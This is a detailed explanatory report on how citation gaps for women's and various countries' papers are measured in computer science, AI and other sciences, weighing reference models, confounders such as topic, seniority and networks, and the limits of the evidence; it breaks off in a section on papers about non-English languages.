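Average citation gaps are calculated from papers that may differ in age, subject and venue. To adjust for such differences, researchers can count the papers by women in the reference lists of citing papers, then compare that count with the number expected if the citing authors had picked at random from a pool of suitable papers. The rule for picking at random is called a reference model. If women's papers receive fewer citations than the model predicts, the difference is their under-citation. Its size depends heavily on which papers the pool includes.

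### The random-draws model

The best-known version of the method comes from neuroscience. Dworkin, Linn and colleagues (2020), in *The extent and drivers of gender imbalance in neuroscience reference lists*, collected 61,416 articles published in five leading journals since 1995. They labeled each article MM, MW, WM or WW, where the first letter gives the inferred gender of the first author (M for man, W for woman) and the second letter gives that of the last author. They examined the reference lists of articles from 2009 to 2018, excluding self-citations.

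In the random-draws model, every earlier article in the dataset is equally likely to appear in a reference list. If 8% of the earlier articles are WW and a new article cites 25 of them, the model expects two of the 25 to be WW. Adding up these numbers across all reference lists gives the expected total, and a simple formula compares it with the real one:

over-citation = (observed citations − expected citations) ÷ expected citations

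A negative result means under-citation. WW articles would have received 8.3% of the 303,886 citations under random draws, but they received 5.8%, which is 30.2% fewer citations than expected. MM articles received 11.6% more than expected.

Under random draws, a review in a famous journal and a minor report by a newcomer are equally likely to be cited. Dworkin's team therefore made a second estimate, using a statistical model to calculate the chance that an article similar to each cited one would be MM, MW, WM or WW, given its date, journal, number of authors, type (review or research) and the number of papers its first and last authors had published. If 10% of similar articles are WW, each citation to the article adds 0.1 to the expected WW total. With this estimate, the WW shortfall fell to 13.9%, so more than half of the original shortfall was associated with these other characteristics.

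### Matching on topic, country, venue and popularity

Nakajima and colleagues applied the method to computer science in their 2026 study and added two stricter models. All three of their models go through the citation network and replace each cited paper with a random one, so every paper keeps the same number of references. The models differ in which replacements they allow:

- **Random draws** allow any paper that is at most ten years older than the citing paper and doesn't share authors with it or with close collaborators.
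- **Homophilic draws** also require the replacement to have the same country, research topic and venue rank as the paper it replaces.
- **Preferential draws** also require it to have collected roughly as many citations so far. The model groups papers into bands of 0–1, 2–6, 7–19 and 20–53 citations, and so on. It works from the oldest citing paper to the newest and updates the counts as it goes, so papers that pick up citations early tend to attract more.

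The choice of model can determine whether a paper appears to under-cite WW papers. Suppose there are 500 papers on image recognition, 10 of them WW, and 500 on how people use computers, 60 of them WW. A new paper cites 50 papers on image recognition, one of which is WW. With random draws, the expected number of WW papers is 3.5, because 7% of all the papers are WW, and the under-citation is 71%. With homophilic draws, which come only from image recognition, the expected number is one, because 2% of those papers are WW, and there is no under-citation.

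The team ran each model 100 times. The average across the runs is the expected number of citations, and the standard deviation is a measure of how much the count varies by chance. Dividing the difference between observed and expected citations by this standard deviation gives a Z score. The team treated a Z score above 3.09 or below −3.09 as statistically significant.

For example, MM papers cited WW papers 21,853 times. The expected number under the random-draws model was 29,689.9, with a standard deviation of 170.9. The shortfall of 7,836.9 citations is an under-citation of 26.4%, with a Z score of −45.9. This percentage is not adjusted for topic, country or venue. Under homophilic draws, the expected number falls to 24,817.9 and the under-citation to 11.9%.

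| Citations received by WW papers | From MM papers | From WW papers | From all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 21,853 | 4,760 | 35,887 |
| Expected, random draws | 29,690 (−26.4%) | 2,175 (+118.9%) | 39,688 (−9.6%) |
| Expected, homophilic draws | 24,818 (−11.9%) | 4,232 (+12.5%) | 38,306 (−6.3%) |
| Expected, preferential draws | 24,632 (−11.3%) | 4,337 (+9.7%) | 38,292 (−6.3%) |

The percentages compare the observed number with each expected number. The article's main text gives the overall shortfall under random draws as 10.1%, but the 9.6% shown here comes from the counts in its supplement.

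Topic, country and venue rank account for over half of the shortfall in citations from MM papers and most of the surplus from WW papers, but only about a third of the overall shortfall. Matching on popularity as well makes almost no difference. Dworkin's team similarly found that in neuroscience the imbalance looked much the same in the more-cited and less-cited halves of the literature. A small group of very highly cited papers by men therefore probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

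### Which reference lists cite fewer women

The computer science network contains 394,432 conference and journal papers and 752,742 citations between them. Under preferential draws, WW papers received 2,405 fewer citations than expected. They received 2,779 fewer than expected from MM papers, 49 fewer from papers by a man and a woman, and 423 more from other WW papers. MM papers account for the whole shortfall partly because they make three-quarters of all citations, but they also under-cite WW papers at a higher rate.

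That difference persisted when the team compared 10,985 WW papers with MM papers matched by year, country, subfield and number of references. The MM papers cited WW papers 10.7% less than expected, while the WW papers cited WW papers 7.8% more than expected. *Gender Homophily* describes a similar split in the life sciences. Neither result shows whether authors prefer to cite their own gender or tend to work on the same problems as others of their gender.

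The effect on the typical paper is small. WW papers averaged 1.66 citations from other papers in the network instead of the expected 1.77, a shortfall of 2,405 citations across 21,672 papers, or one for every nine papers. Total citation counts are higher because most citations come from papers outside the network.

The imbalance was stronger in MM papers with a prominent first or last author, defined as someone in the top 1% of their gender by the researchers' measure of highly cited work. These papers cited WW papers 19.2% less than expected, compared with 11.6% less for similar MM papers without a prominent author. WW papers without a prominent author cited other WW papers 18.7% more than expected, while those with one cited them 2.8% less than expected. The researchers suggest that prominent women may adopt the citation habits of a mostly male field. However, the comparison among WW papers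 uses only 741 pairs of papers, and prominent women may also work on different topics within the same subfield.

Nakajima and colleagues report contradictory results on co-author networks. According to their main text, MM papers show a stronger imbalance when their authors have worked with a high proportion of men. But in their supplementary table, these papers cited WW papers 10.9% less than expected, while MM papers whose authors had worked with a lower proportion of men cited them 15.9% less. Either the text or the table's columns must be wrong, so the finding can't support a conclusion in either direction.

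In neuroscience, Dworkin and colleagues found that the median article with men as first and last authors (an MM article) had a share of citations to other MM articles 5.5 percentage points higher than expected. They estimated that this excess would fall to 3.5 points if its authors' past collaborators had the same gender mix as the field, so co-author networks could account for about a third of it.

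### Conferences, top venues and AI

WW conference papers received 11.5% fewer citations than expected under preferential draws, while WW journal papers received 3.8% fewer. Conference papers were also less likely to cite women. MM conference papers cited WW papers 18.3% less than expected, compared with 9.5% less for similar MM journal papers. The researchers suggest that tight deadlines and page limits may lead conference authors to cite well-known work, but they didn't test this.

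CORE, an Australasian ranking, sorts computer science conferences into A*, A, B and C. The shortfall was largest at A* conferences, which include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. WW papers there received 4,391 citations instead of the expected 5,360, or 18.1% fewer. These papers make up 8% of WW papers in the network but account for 40% of the missing citations. MM papers at the same conferences exceeded their expected total by nearly as many citations, but this was only 0.7% more than expected because there are many more MM papers.

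The shortfall doesn't rise steadily with prestige, however. It was 10.0% at B conferences but only 2.5% at A conferences, where it was not statistically significant. In journals, it was 5.8% in the top quarter, absent in the second and 8.3% in the third. Anyone who attributes the imbalance to prestige would have to explain why it nearly disappears just below the top and then returns.

The study has no separate category for machine learning, whose papers fall mainly under artificial intelligence and computer vision. In artificial intelligence, WW papers received 6,324 citations instead of the expected 7,000, or 9.7% fewer, while MM papers received 2.0% more than expected. In computer vision, WW papers received 1,787 citations instead of the expected 2,209, or 19.1% fewer, while MM papers received 1.4% more. Metascience's *Citation Imbalance and Gendered Citation Practices*, a conference talk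 abstract, describes machine learning and computer vision as popular subfields with a higher imbalance but gives no figures.

These estimates vary a great deal between datasets. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues, 2024) applied a first version of the same team's models to 99,329 conference papers from 2000 to 2020. The table compares the under- or over-citation of WW papers in the two studies, using preferential draws in both.

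| WW papers | 2024 study, conferences only | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| All conferences | −21% | −11.5% |
| A* conferences | −35% | −18.1% |
| A conferences | −11% | −2.5% |
| B conferences | −17% | −10.0% |
| C conferences | −9% | −1.8% |
| Artificial intelligence | −26% | −9.7% |
| Computer vision | −27% | −19.1% |
| Signal processing | +14% | −11.0% |

The subfield figures for 2026 include journal papers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The conference figures are more comparable, and the overall shortfall there still fell by nearly half. The newer study covers more years, counts citations from journal papers and excludes every citation between papers that share an author, whereas the older one excluded only self-citations by first and last authors. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

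Both studies found the largest shortfall at A* conferences and the second largest at B conferences. Many of the same papers appear in both studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The signal-processing result changed direction, but the 2024 figure was based on only 79 WW papers, so a few well-cited ones could have produced it.

Nakajima and colleagues also ranked the conference papers by citations in 2024, after adjusting for year and subfield. Papers with a woman as first or last author were rarer near the top of the real ranking than near the top of any of the three models' rankings. This fits the larger average gaps among highly cited papers in AI.

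### Changes over time and the comparison with physics

In computer science, women's share of authors has risen considerably since 1990, but the under-citation of WW papers has stayed roughly stable. In neuroscience, the difference between the actual and expected share of citations going to MM articles widened by about 0.41 percentage points a year between 2009 and 2018. It widened because women were writing more of the articles available to cite, which lowered the expected share for MM articles, while the actual share barely changed.

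In *Citation inequity and gendered citation practices in contemporary physics*, Teich, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the neuroscience method to 35 physics journals. Papers with a woman as first or last author received 3.2% fewer citations than expected. Combining the MW, WM and WW papers in computer science gives a similar shortfall of 2.4% under preferential draws. In neuroscience, the combined shortfall was about 7.5% after adjusting for other article characteristics. These fields look more alike on this combined measure than on WW papers alone, although the models match papers on different characteristics.

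The physics study also compared citations to more and less familiar work. Papers with a woman as first or last author received 1.8% fewer citations than expected from papers in the same subfield and 7.4% fewer from papers in other subfields. The shortfall was also larger when the citing and cited papers had no author in common. Nearly all of the imbalance in citations to less familiar work came from MM papers, because papers with a woman as first or last author cited such work by men and women about equally.

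One interpretation is that authors rely more on reputation when they know less about a subject, and that reputation favours men. But the model matches cited papers by journal, not by detailed topic. A physicist who cites an astronomy paper will probably choose one relevant to their own work. If men write more of those papers, the model's expected number of citations to women will be too high, and the error will be largest when authors cite outside their own subfield.

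Citation of women's papers, relative to the expected number, was about 1.5 percentage points higher for every ten additional entries in a reference list. Teich and colleagues suggest that authors with little space cite the work they consider more deserving, and that this judgment favours men. The relationship was weak for individual papers, and long lists may also be more common in subjects where more women work.

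### How reliable the expected numbers are

The computer science network includes only a small part of the literature. Nakajima's team began with 3,720,575 papers and could determine the authors' country and gender for 1,399,106 of them. Of these, 672,082 had appeared in ranked venues, or 18% of the original papers. A citation remains only if both the citing and the cited paper do, so if the two were independent, only about 3% of citations would remain. After further exclusions, the network had fewer than two citations per paper, a small part of a typical reference list.

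Some of these exclusions affected women more than men. WW papers made up 6.6% of papers after the team assigned gender, but only 5.5% of the final network. One reason is that the team removed papers that neither made nor received citations within the network. Putting those papers back increases the WW shortfall from about 6.3% to 7.2%. Putting self-citations back reduces the shortfall to 5.0%, even though both MM and WW papers then look more inclined to cite their own group.

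Coverage is weakest for authors in China, who make up 16.2% of the authors whose country the researchers could determine but only 1.8% of those who also received a gender label. The results therefore provide little information about citations to or from Chinese research, which is a serious omission for AI.

Strict matching can also hide part of an imbalance. The pool of possible replacements always includes the cited paper itself. If no other paper has the same topic, country and venue rank, the model has to pick the cited paper again, so the observed and expected numbers are equal by construction. If such cases made up 40% of the expected citations to WW papers and the shortfall were 10% among the rest, the reported overall shortfall would be 6%. This effect may account for some of the drop between random and homophilic draws, but the supplement doesn't report how many citations had no alternative.

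Publication date could bias the estimate the other way. The models allow replacements from anywhere in the previous ten years and don't match the cited paper's year. The share of papers with a woman as first or last author rose by about half a percentage point a year and averages 24% in the network. If cited papers are on average a year older than the model's replacements, this alone would lower women's expected share by about 2%, compared with a total shortfall of 2.4% for this group. Matching papers on their citations so far may correct for some of this, since older papers have had more time to be cited.

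*First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) attributes the citation gap between men and women in physics to the advantage of publishing early on a subject. Most of its tests found no significant difference in how much women and men gained from publishing earlier. If this explanation is right, men could be cited more because they more often published first, and a model that matches papers by topic but not date would count that lead as under-citation of women.

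The very large Z scores also overstate how certain the results are. Redrawing each citation separately treats the 752,742 citations as almost independent, but many of them go to the same papers. Under random draws, the standard deviation for citations to WW papers is 202, so a single paper with 200 citations could shift the result by about one standard deviation.

Dworkin and colleagues used a more demanding test. They kept the real citations and redrew the gender labels of the cited articles, so a highly cited article stayed highly cited whichever label it received. MW articles had a shortfall of about 1,300 citations. This would be roughly eight standard deviations if the citations were independent, but the test gave a p-value of 0.86 after correction for multiple comparisons, so chance could easily explain it. The WW shortfall remained significant, with a p-value of 0.003. The computer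 science results need the same test before their Z scores can be relied on.

Matching on venue rank holds a possible mediator constant, so the estimate leaves out any citations that women lose because top conferences reject their papers. Matching on past citations could hide earlier bias in the same way, because a paper that readers had already overlooked would be expected to receive few citations. The preferential-draws model partly avoids this by using citation counts from its own redrawn network instead of real ones. It gives the same 6.3% shortfall as homophilic draws, so this choice matters less than venue rank.

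The models' biggest limitation is that they don't measure how useful a paper was to the person citing it. They treat papers with the same topic label, country and venue rank as interchangeable, even if one introduced a widely used dataset and another reported a minor improvement. The topic labels may also be too broad. *Same-gender citations do not indicate a substantial gender homophily bias* (Tekles, Auspurg and Bornmann, 2022) found little evidence that scientists favour their own gender once topics were defined very narrowly. Dworkin's team found that adding subdisciplines made little difference in one neuroscience journal, but those categories were probably much broader. In computer science, the remaining 6.3% could therefore include differences in subject matter that the topic labels miss, as well as any effect of the authors' names.

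## Explanations for the gap: seniority, topic, networks and selection

Women's papers can receive fewer citations even if no reader reacts to a woman's name. Women may have shorter careers, work on subjects that attract fewer citations, know fewer people who might cite them, or have fewer papers of their own to cite. Researchers have examined career length, research area, team composition and writing style in AI or one of its subfields. Most of the evidence on self-citation, professional networks and hidden first names comes from biomedicine and other fields, where women make up a larger share of authors and most papers appear in journals.

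### Career length and dropout

Experienced researchers have more earlier work and more contacts, so their new papers reach readers more easily. If the men in a field have been publishing for longer than the women, their papers tend to get more citations. In the life sciences, the difference in experience is large. *Gender Homophily*, by Zhou, Chai and Freeman, covers 2.4 million articles from 2002 to 2017 with first authors in the United States. Female last authors averaged 13.1 years of experience and 37 publications, while male last authors averaged 17.5 years and 70 publications.

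The difference in seniority looks much smaller in AI. Ding and colleagues found that women had published their first paper 16.3 years ago on average, compared with 16.9 years for all scholars in the dataset. The difference between women and men may be somewhat larger, but it probably explains little of the gap of about a fifth in citations per paper. In language processing, Mohammad found that women received fewer citations than men of the same academic age during the first fifteen years, but slightly more after that.

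Women also leave science earlier. Across 16 scientific disciplines, 29.4% of women and 33.6% of men were still publishing 19 years after their first paper, according to earlier work summarised in Kwiek and Szymula's *Survivors in science* (2026). Ding and colleagues found little sign of this in AI. They sorted scholars into four groups by how their citations changed over time, and in each group the share of women who had stopped publishing was within 1.5 percentage points of the overall share. But their dataset excludes anyone with fewer than 100 citations, so it misses many people who left early. AI researchers who stop publishing may also still be doing research. About 12% of scholars who worked only in industry had stopped publishing since 2018, compared with 6% of the others.

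If dropout caused the citation gap, women and men who stayed equally long should receive similar numbers of citations. Kwiek and Szymula followed 41,424 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000, wrote at least ten papers and were still publishing in 2020–2023. They gave each scientist an average score based on how each paper's citations over four years compared with the norm for its field. They found no significant difference between women and men in 11 of 16 disciplines. Men scored higher in four, including mathematics (1.07 versus 0.89), and women scored higher in engineering (1.41 versus 1.25).

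Computing was one of the 11, with averages of 1.53 for women and 1.62 for men. But the sample included only 247 women in computing, and scores varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 7% advantage for women to a 19% advantage for men. The result is compatible both with no gap and with a gap much larger than the 6.3% shortfall that Nakajima and colleagues measured for papers with women as both first and last author.

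Equal citations among researchers who stay in the field also don't show that everyone was treated equally. Suppose 100 women and 100 men do equally good work. Sixty of the men average 20 citations per paper and 40 average 10, but because of bias, only 40 of the women average 20 and 60 average 10. If everyone averaging 10 leaves the field, the remaining women and men all average 20. A study of those who remain would find no gap because the women who lost citations to bias are no longer in the sample.

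### Self-citation

Men cite their own papers more often than women do. King, Bergstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Men Set Their Own Cites High*, examined 1.5 million papers in JSTOR, a digital archive covering many academic fields. They counted self-citations per authorship, where one author's name on one paper is one authorship. Men averaged 0.425 and women 0.272, so the men's rate was 56% higher. In the last two decades of the data, which end in 2011, it was 70% higher.

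Self-citations may also attract other citations. King and colleagues cite an estimate that each self-citation leads to about three citations from other researchers over five years. Part of that association could arise because authors cite their better papers more often.

JSTOR doesn't identify individual authors, so the team couldn't tell whether men were more willing to cite themselves or just had more papers to cite. *Self-citation is the hallmark of productive authors, of any gender* (Mishra, Fegley and colleagues, 2018) separated these explanations in a study of 1.6 million biomedical papers. Among first authors, 5.79% of men's references and 3.95% of women's were to their own work, so the men's rate was 46% higher. Among authors with the same number of earlier papers, the men's rate was only about 2% higher for first authors and about 2% lower for last authors. Both differences were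 within the error rates of the tools that identified authors and inferred their gender.

*Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals* likewise attributes most of the difference to the number of earlier papers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Gender Bias in Astronomical Publications from Citation Counts* (Caplar, Tacchella and Birrer, 2016) found that women cited themselves more than men did, but that this difference disappeared among similar papers.

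Women therefore don't seem to be more reluctant to cite themselves. Self-citation can still widen the citation gap, because men on average have more papers to cite. In *Gender Homophily*, excluding self-citations reduced the average gap between papers with male and female last authors from 1.93 to 1.57 citations, about a fifth. In computer science, self-citation can't explain the shortfall that Nakajima and colleagues found, because they excluded self-citations.

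### Team size and composition

Papers with more authors tend to get more citations, partly because each author has their own contacts. Women in AI don't seem to be at a disadvantage in number of co-authors. In Ding and colleagues' sample, papers averaged five co-authors whether the first author was a woman or a man. Papers with female last authors also averaged five, while those with male last authors averaged four.

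The mix of women and men could also matter. The peak that Zhang and colleagues found for language-processing teams, where one gender makes up about 10% of the authors, comes from an equation they fitted to citations in the first two years:

ln(citations + 1) = 0.844B − 2.288B² + terms for team size, institution, topic, year and other features

B measures gender diversity. To calculate it, one squares the shares of women and men and subtracts both squares from 1, so it is 0 for a single-gender team and 0.5 for an evenly split one. The equation gives these predictions:

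| Team | B | Citations + 1, compared with a single-gender team |
|---|---|---|
| One woman and nine men, or the reverse | 0.18 | +8% |
| One woman and three men, or the reverse | 0.375 | −0.5% |
| One woman and two men, or the reverse | 0.444 | −7% |
| One woman and one man | 0.5 | −14% |

For teams of two to four authors, the usual size, the equation predicts no benefit from mixing women and men. The peak gain of 8% is also small compared with the 28% gain associated with having an author at a highly ranked institution.

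The data provide little evidence about the peak. About 47% of the papers had single-gender teams, and the median value of B was 0.278, so fewer than 3% of papers can lie between 0 and 0.278, where the peak falls. The peak's position depends mainly on assuming that a simple curve describes the whole range. The equation also leaves out the authors' experience and past publications, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

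### Writing style and self-promotion

Authors may attract more citations by presenting their results more confidently or choosing more memorable titles. Ding and colleagues looked for differences of this kind between women and men in papers by AI researchers, and found only small ones. Abstracts averaged 160 words when the first author was a woman and 153 when he was a man. A program classified 15.0% of women's titles and 14.2% of men's as catchy, for example because they contained a question or a quotation. In a test, about a fifth of the titles the program marked as catchy were not, so errors could account for this difference.

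Abstracts with female first authors used 3.7% more positive words than the average paper, whereas one might expect fewer if women were underselling their work. Women and men scored the same on a measure of whether abstracts report state-of-the-art results.

Some stylistic differences may come from subject matter. Women's abstracts had 9% more words about the past, such as "was" and "obtained", which would be common in the medical papers also in the sample. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether any of these features affected citations, so writing style is a possible explanation for the gap, but there is little evidence for it.

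### Topic and homophily

The share of women varies between subfields of AI. In Ding and colleagues' data, women were 27% of researchers in natural language processing and 13% in robotics. Authors who cite work in their own subfield can therefore seem to prefer citing their own gender, even if they ignore gender.

Suppose robotics and language processing each have 100 earlier papers, and women wrote 10 of the robotics papers and 40 of the language processing papers. Each topic then gains 100 new papers, with the same numbers by women, and each new paper cites ten earlier papers on its topic at random. Earlier papers by women and by men both average ten citations. But 34% of the citations from women's new papers go to women, compared with 22% of those from men's, because a larger share of women's papers are on language processing.

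This kind of homophily doesn't create an average gap by itself, but a gap can appear if one topic grows faster. If 200 new papers came out in robotics instead of 100, the earlier robotics papers would average 20 citations. Men's papers across both topics would then average 16 citations and women's 12.

A real preference for citing one's own gender reduces citations to women when they are a minority, even if men and women share the preference equally, because there are fewer women to cite them. Suppose men wrote 80 of the 100 earlier papers on a single topic and write 80 of the 100 new ones. Without any preference, each new paper's ten citations would go to eight papers by men and two by women, and earlier papers by either gender would average 10 citations. If every author shifted one citation to their own gender, men's papers would average 10.75 citations and women's 7. If women and men each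 wrote half the papers, the shifts would cancel out.

*Gender Homophily* found that, in the life sciences, papers led by women received more citations from other papers led by women and fewer from papers led by men, whatever the share of women in the research area. The overall citation gap shrank as that share rose and disappeared once women were in the majority.

Studies disagree about how much same-gender citation reflects preference. Tekles and colleagues attribute most of it to narrow topics, while Zhou, Chai and Freeman found that some homophily remained after adjusting for field, journal, institution, team size and the authors' experience and past record. Over three years, papers with a female last author received 0.13 more citations from papers led by women and 0.42 fewer from papers led by men than those with a male last author, a net shortfall of 0.28 citations, or 20% of the average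 gap. For first authors, the shortfall was 0.19 citations, or 26% of the average first-author gap. Dividing the articles into 59,411 narrower scientific concepts reduced these shortfalls only to 0.26 and 0.17.

They then paired each article with the most similar one from the same year, using PubMed's tool for finding related articles. Within these pairs, papers led by women no longer received significantly more citations from papers led by women. Their shortfall in citations from papers led by men shrank by about half but remained significant.

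The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both indicate that narrow topics account for much of the homophily. Zhou, Chai and Freeman still find that men's papers cite women's papers slightly less, but this could be because even the most similar available article may differ in subject or usefulness.

In computer science, a shortfall remained after matching on topic, country and venue rank, but the topic categories are probably much broader than these pairs of similar articles. Pairing machine learning papers by their abstracts would show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from narrower differences in subject.

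### Professional networks and first names

Researchers often cite people they know, and their collaborators tend to share their gender. In Ding and colleagues' sample, women were first author on 36% of papers with a female last author, compared with 18% of those with a male last author. Some of this difference may again reflect the uneven spread of women across subfields.

*Researchers collaborate with same-gendered colleagues more often than expected* found that same-gender collaboration in the life sciences remained more common than chance would predict, even after strict adjustments for differences between subfields. In many journals, the share of women among co-authors was over ten percentage points higher for female authors than for male authors.

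To see whether networks affect citations, Zhou, Chai and Freeman counted the people who had written a paper with any of an article's authors in the previous three years. In the analysis that grouped articles by the last author's gender, having 50 more male collaborators was associated with 0.60 more citations from papers led by men. Having 50 more female collaborators was associated with 0.20 more citations from papers led by women, but 0.65 fewer from papers led by men. Collaborator counts explained part of the gender homophily in citations, though the researchers consider topic more important. Networks and topic are hard to separate because people usually collaborate with others who study similar things.

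The same study also tested whether readers react to first names. Some authors appear as "Jennifer Smith" on one paper and "J. Smith" on another. If men cite women less because of their names, papers by "J. Smith" should get more citations from men. The researchers compared 797,382 articles whose last authors had published under both forms, and found no significant difference for women. A similar test of 381,957 articles, based on first authors, gave the same result.

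This is the closest these citation studies come to the swap between Laura and Martin Schmidt, and it counts against a large effect of names. The researchers' claim that it helps rule out discrimination based on names is too strong. Readers may already know an author who has published several papers, or see her full name when they look her up. The citation shortfall that remains after adjustment is also small, so a name effect that explains part of it could be hard to detect. The result may not carry over to machine learning, where readers often first see a paper as a preprint by someone they don't know.

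### When adding controls misleads

Adjusting for more differences between papers can make a comparison worse if one of those differences is a mediator, such as acceptance. Suppose conferences accept 20% of women's papers and 30% of men's, and accepted papers earn 40 citations while rejected ones earn 10. Women's papers average 16 citations and men's 19, but the gap disappears when a study compares papers within the same venue.

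Whether the gap has been explained depends on why the acceptance rates differ. If the papers were equally good, unfair decisions caused the whole gap of three citations, and adjusting for venue hid it. If women submitted weaker papers because they had less computing time or worse mentoring, the decisions may have been fair, and the gap came from those earlier disadvantages. The citation counts are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about acceptance decisions.

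Comparing accepted papers can also hide bias among readers. If conferences hold women to a higher standard, the women's papers they accept will be better on average than the men's. Suppose those papers would receive 44 citations on average under men's names but receive only 40 under women's. If accepted papers by men also average 40, the study again finds no gap, even though women were at a disadvantage both in review and among readers.

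Authors' past records raise the same problem. Zhou, Chai and Freeman adjusted for earlier citations, which averaged 1,452 for female last authors and 2,898 for male ones. If women received too few citations for their earlier work, a woman had to do better work than a man to reach the same total, so the adjustment removes part of the effect of gender. The 20–26% of the gap that remains could therefore understate this effect, or overstate it if the study missed relevant differences between the papers. Adjusting for research topic is reasonable if women and men have different interests, but it can hide part of the problem if women choose topics because men exclude them from others.

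Controls can also make a gap larger. Caplar and colleagues studied about 150,000 astronomy papers from five journals. Over the previous 30 years, papers with a female first author had received about 6% fewer citations than those with a male first author. They then used a statistical model to predict how many citations the women's papers would have received if men had written them, controlling for the first author's seniority, field and region, and for each paper's year, journal, number of authors and number of references. The women's papers had 10.4% fewer citations than predicted, so on balance they must have had features that usually go with more citations. For example, they had about 7% more references.

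Something similar could happen in AI. Ding and colleagues report that 16% of women worked at one of the ten most common organisations in their data, which include Google, Stanford and MIT, compared with 7% of all scholars. If papers from these organisations attract more citations, comparing women and men at the same organisation would widen the measured gap.

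## Country, language and ethnicity

Papers from some countries receive far fewer citations than papers from others. Researchers may favour work from their own country, take less interest in the languages and datasets that foreign authors study, or react badly to non-native English. The evidence below on language comes mainly from AI conferences, but most of the evidence on national preference, and all of the citation and news evidence on ethnicity, covers science as a whole.

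### The gap between countries in language processing

Authors in North America and Western Europe wrote 65% of the about 70,000 language-processing papers that Rungta and colleagues collected, while authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together wrote 3.7%. Among the ten countries that published most, the gap between the highest and lowest national averages grew from 6.31 to 15.11 citations per paper between 2000 and 2021, counting only citations from papers in the collection.

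A growing gap in average citations doesn't show that the less-cited countries fell further behind in relative terms. If one country's average rose from 10 to 24 citations and another's from 4 to 9.6, the gap would grow from 6 to 14.4, but the first country would still have 2.5 times as many. The team doesn't report ratios of the averages. The median for the United States in 2021 was 6, twice India's median of 3.

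The gap also grew as papers aged, from about 3.5 citations after a year or two to about 23 after 15 years. Rungta and colleagues conclude that papers from countries such as India and Spain have a short-lived influence. But the difference in citation counts would widen as citations accumulate even if the ratio stayed the same, so the growing gap doesn't show that these papers lose influence sooner.

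Another of their measures, the Gini coefficient, moved towards equality. It measures how evenly each country spread its references across the ten countries, from 0 for a perfectly even spread to close to 1 for a very uneven one. The average fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021. At that rate it would reach zero in about 39 years, although zero isn't a sensible target because it would require authors to cite every country equally often, however many papers it published. Some of the fall may also have come from research output becoming more evenly spread.

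Rungta and colleagues report that the gaps persist after controlling for venue and subfield, but they didn't use a regression. They compared medians within 13 venues and then, separately, within ten research areas that they identified from phrases in titles. US papers were above the overall median in every venue and every area. Chinese and Indian papers were below it in every venue and most areas. In three areas, the two largest producers had similar numbers of papers:

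| Research area | US papers | US median citations | Chinese papers | Chinese median citations | Chinese median as share of US median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 82 | 7.0 | 65 | 4.0 | 57% |
| Dependency parsing | 96 | 10.5 | 68 | 7.5 | 71% |
| Relation extraction | 100 | 10.0 | 81 | 6.0 | 60% |

None of these comparisons controls for publication year. China became a major producer of papers later than the United States, so its papers have probably had less time to collect citations. The team also controlled for venue and area only separately, and the two together could explain more than either does alone. Mohammad's checks on experience and area have the same limitation.

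### Do researchers favour their own country?

Researchers in each of the ten countries cited papers from their own country more than papers from any other. This isn't necessarily favouritism, since researchers in a country that publishes more have more domestic work to cite. Two studies of science as a whole therefore compared domestic citations with an expected share, and reached opposite conclusions about China.

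Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, examined 3.75 million articles from leading journals in 20 fields, including computer science. They subtracted each country's share of the world's publications from the share of its citations that came from within that country. China had the largest difference, at 42.3 percentage points, and it had grown since 2000. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, randomly rewired the citations among more than 44 million articles, then divided the actual share of home citations by the share in the rewired network. On this measure, China's home bias was low compared with that of other major countries, and it was falling.

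Much of the disagreement comes from subtracting in one study and dividing in the other. Dividing the figures that Qiu and colleagues report puts India and Iran well ahead of China:

| Country | Share of citations from home | Expected share | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | about 15 |
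| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |

The two measures can also move in opposite directions as a country grows. If its expected share rises from 5% to 25% and its actual share from 30% to 60%, the difference grows from 25 to 35 percentage points while the ratio falls from 6 to 2.4. Country size affects both measures. For example, a country that publishes half the world's papers can't have a ratio above 2.

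Home citations may also be deserved because, as Deng and colleagues point out, researchers in a country that leads a field have written much of the work worth citing. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home preference, citations from home were less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the cited article. This suggests that some authors cite compatriots for reasons other than content. Both studies cover only journals, not the conference papers in which most machine learning research appears.

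### Citations to Chinese research

*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 39 million publications from all sciences to estimate which countries cite each other more than expected. The analysis adjusted for the distance between authors' cities and for each city's overall tendency to attract citations, which reflects both quality and reputation. Most countries cited their own work and American work more than expected, and Chinese work less. The under-citation of Chinese work shrank between 2000 and 2022 but didn't disappear.

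*Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) reports that Chinese chemistry articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did. A 28% shortfall remained after adjustment for quality. Only Chinese researchers with unusually strong networks in the United States overcame part of it, so personal contacts probably matter.

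Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 scientists who moved abroad once and compared them with similar scientists who stayed. The movers soon collaborated mostly with people in their new country, but where their citations came from changed only slightly. The country printed on a paper may therefore matter less than national averages suggest. The test is less controlled than a name swap, because movers keep their names, training and reputations, and most moved between a few rich countries and China.

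*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found that Chinese AI patents have much stronger citation links to US AI patents than other Chinese patents do. Chinese inventors evidently build on American AI. These patent links don't show whether American researchers under-cite Chinese AI papers.

### Papers about languages other than English

A researcher in Bangladesh has more reason than most to study Bengali, but fewer people need a Bengali dataset than an English one, so a paper on Bengali may get fewer citations even if every reader judges it fairly. Reviewers may also penalize a paper for its choice of language, for instance by demanding results in Japanese when the paper makes claims only about Korean.

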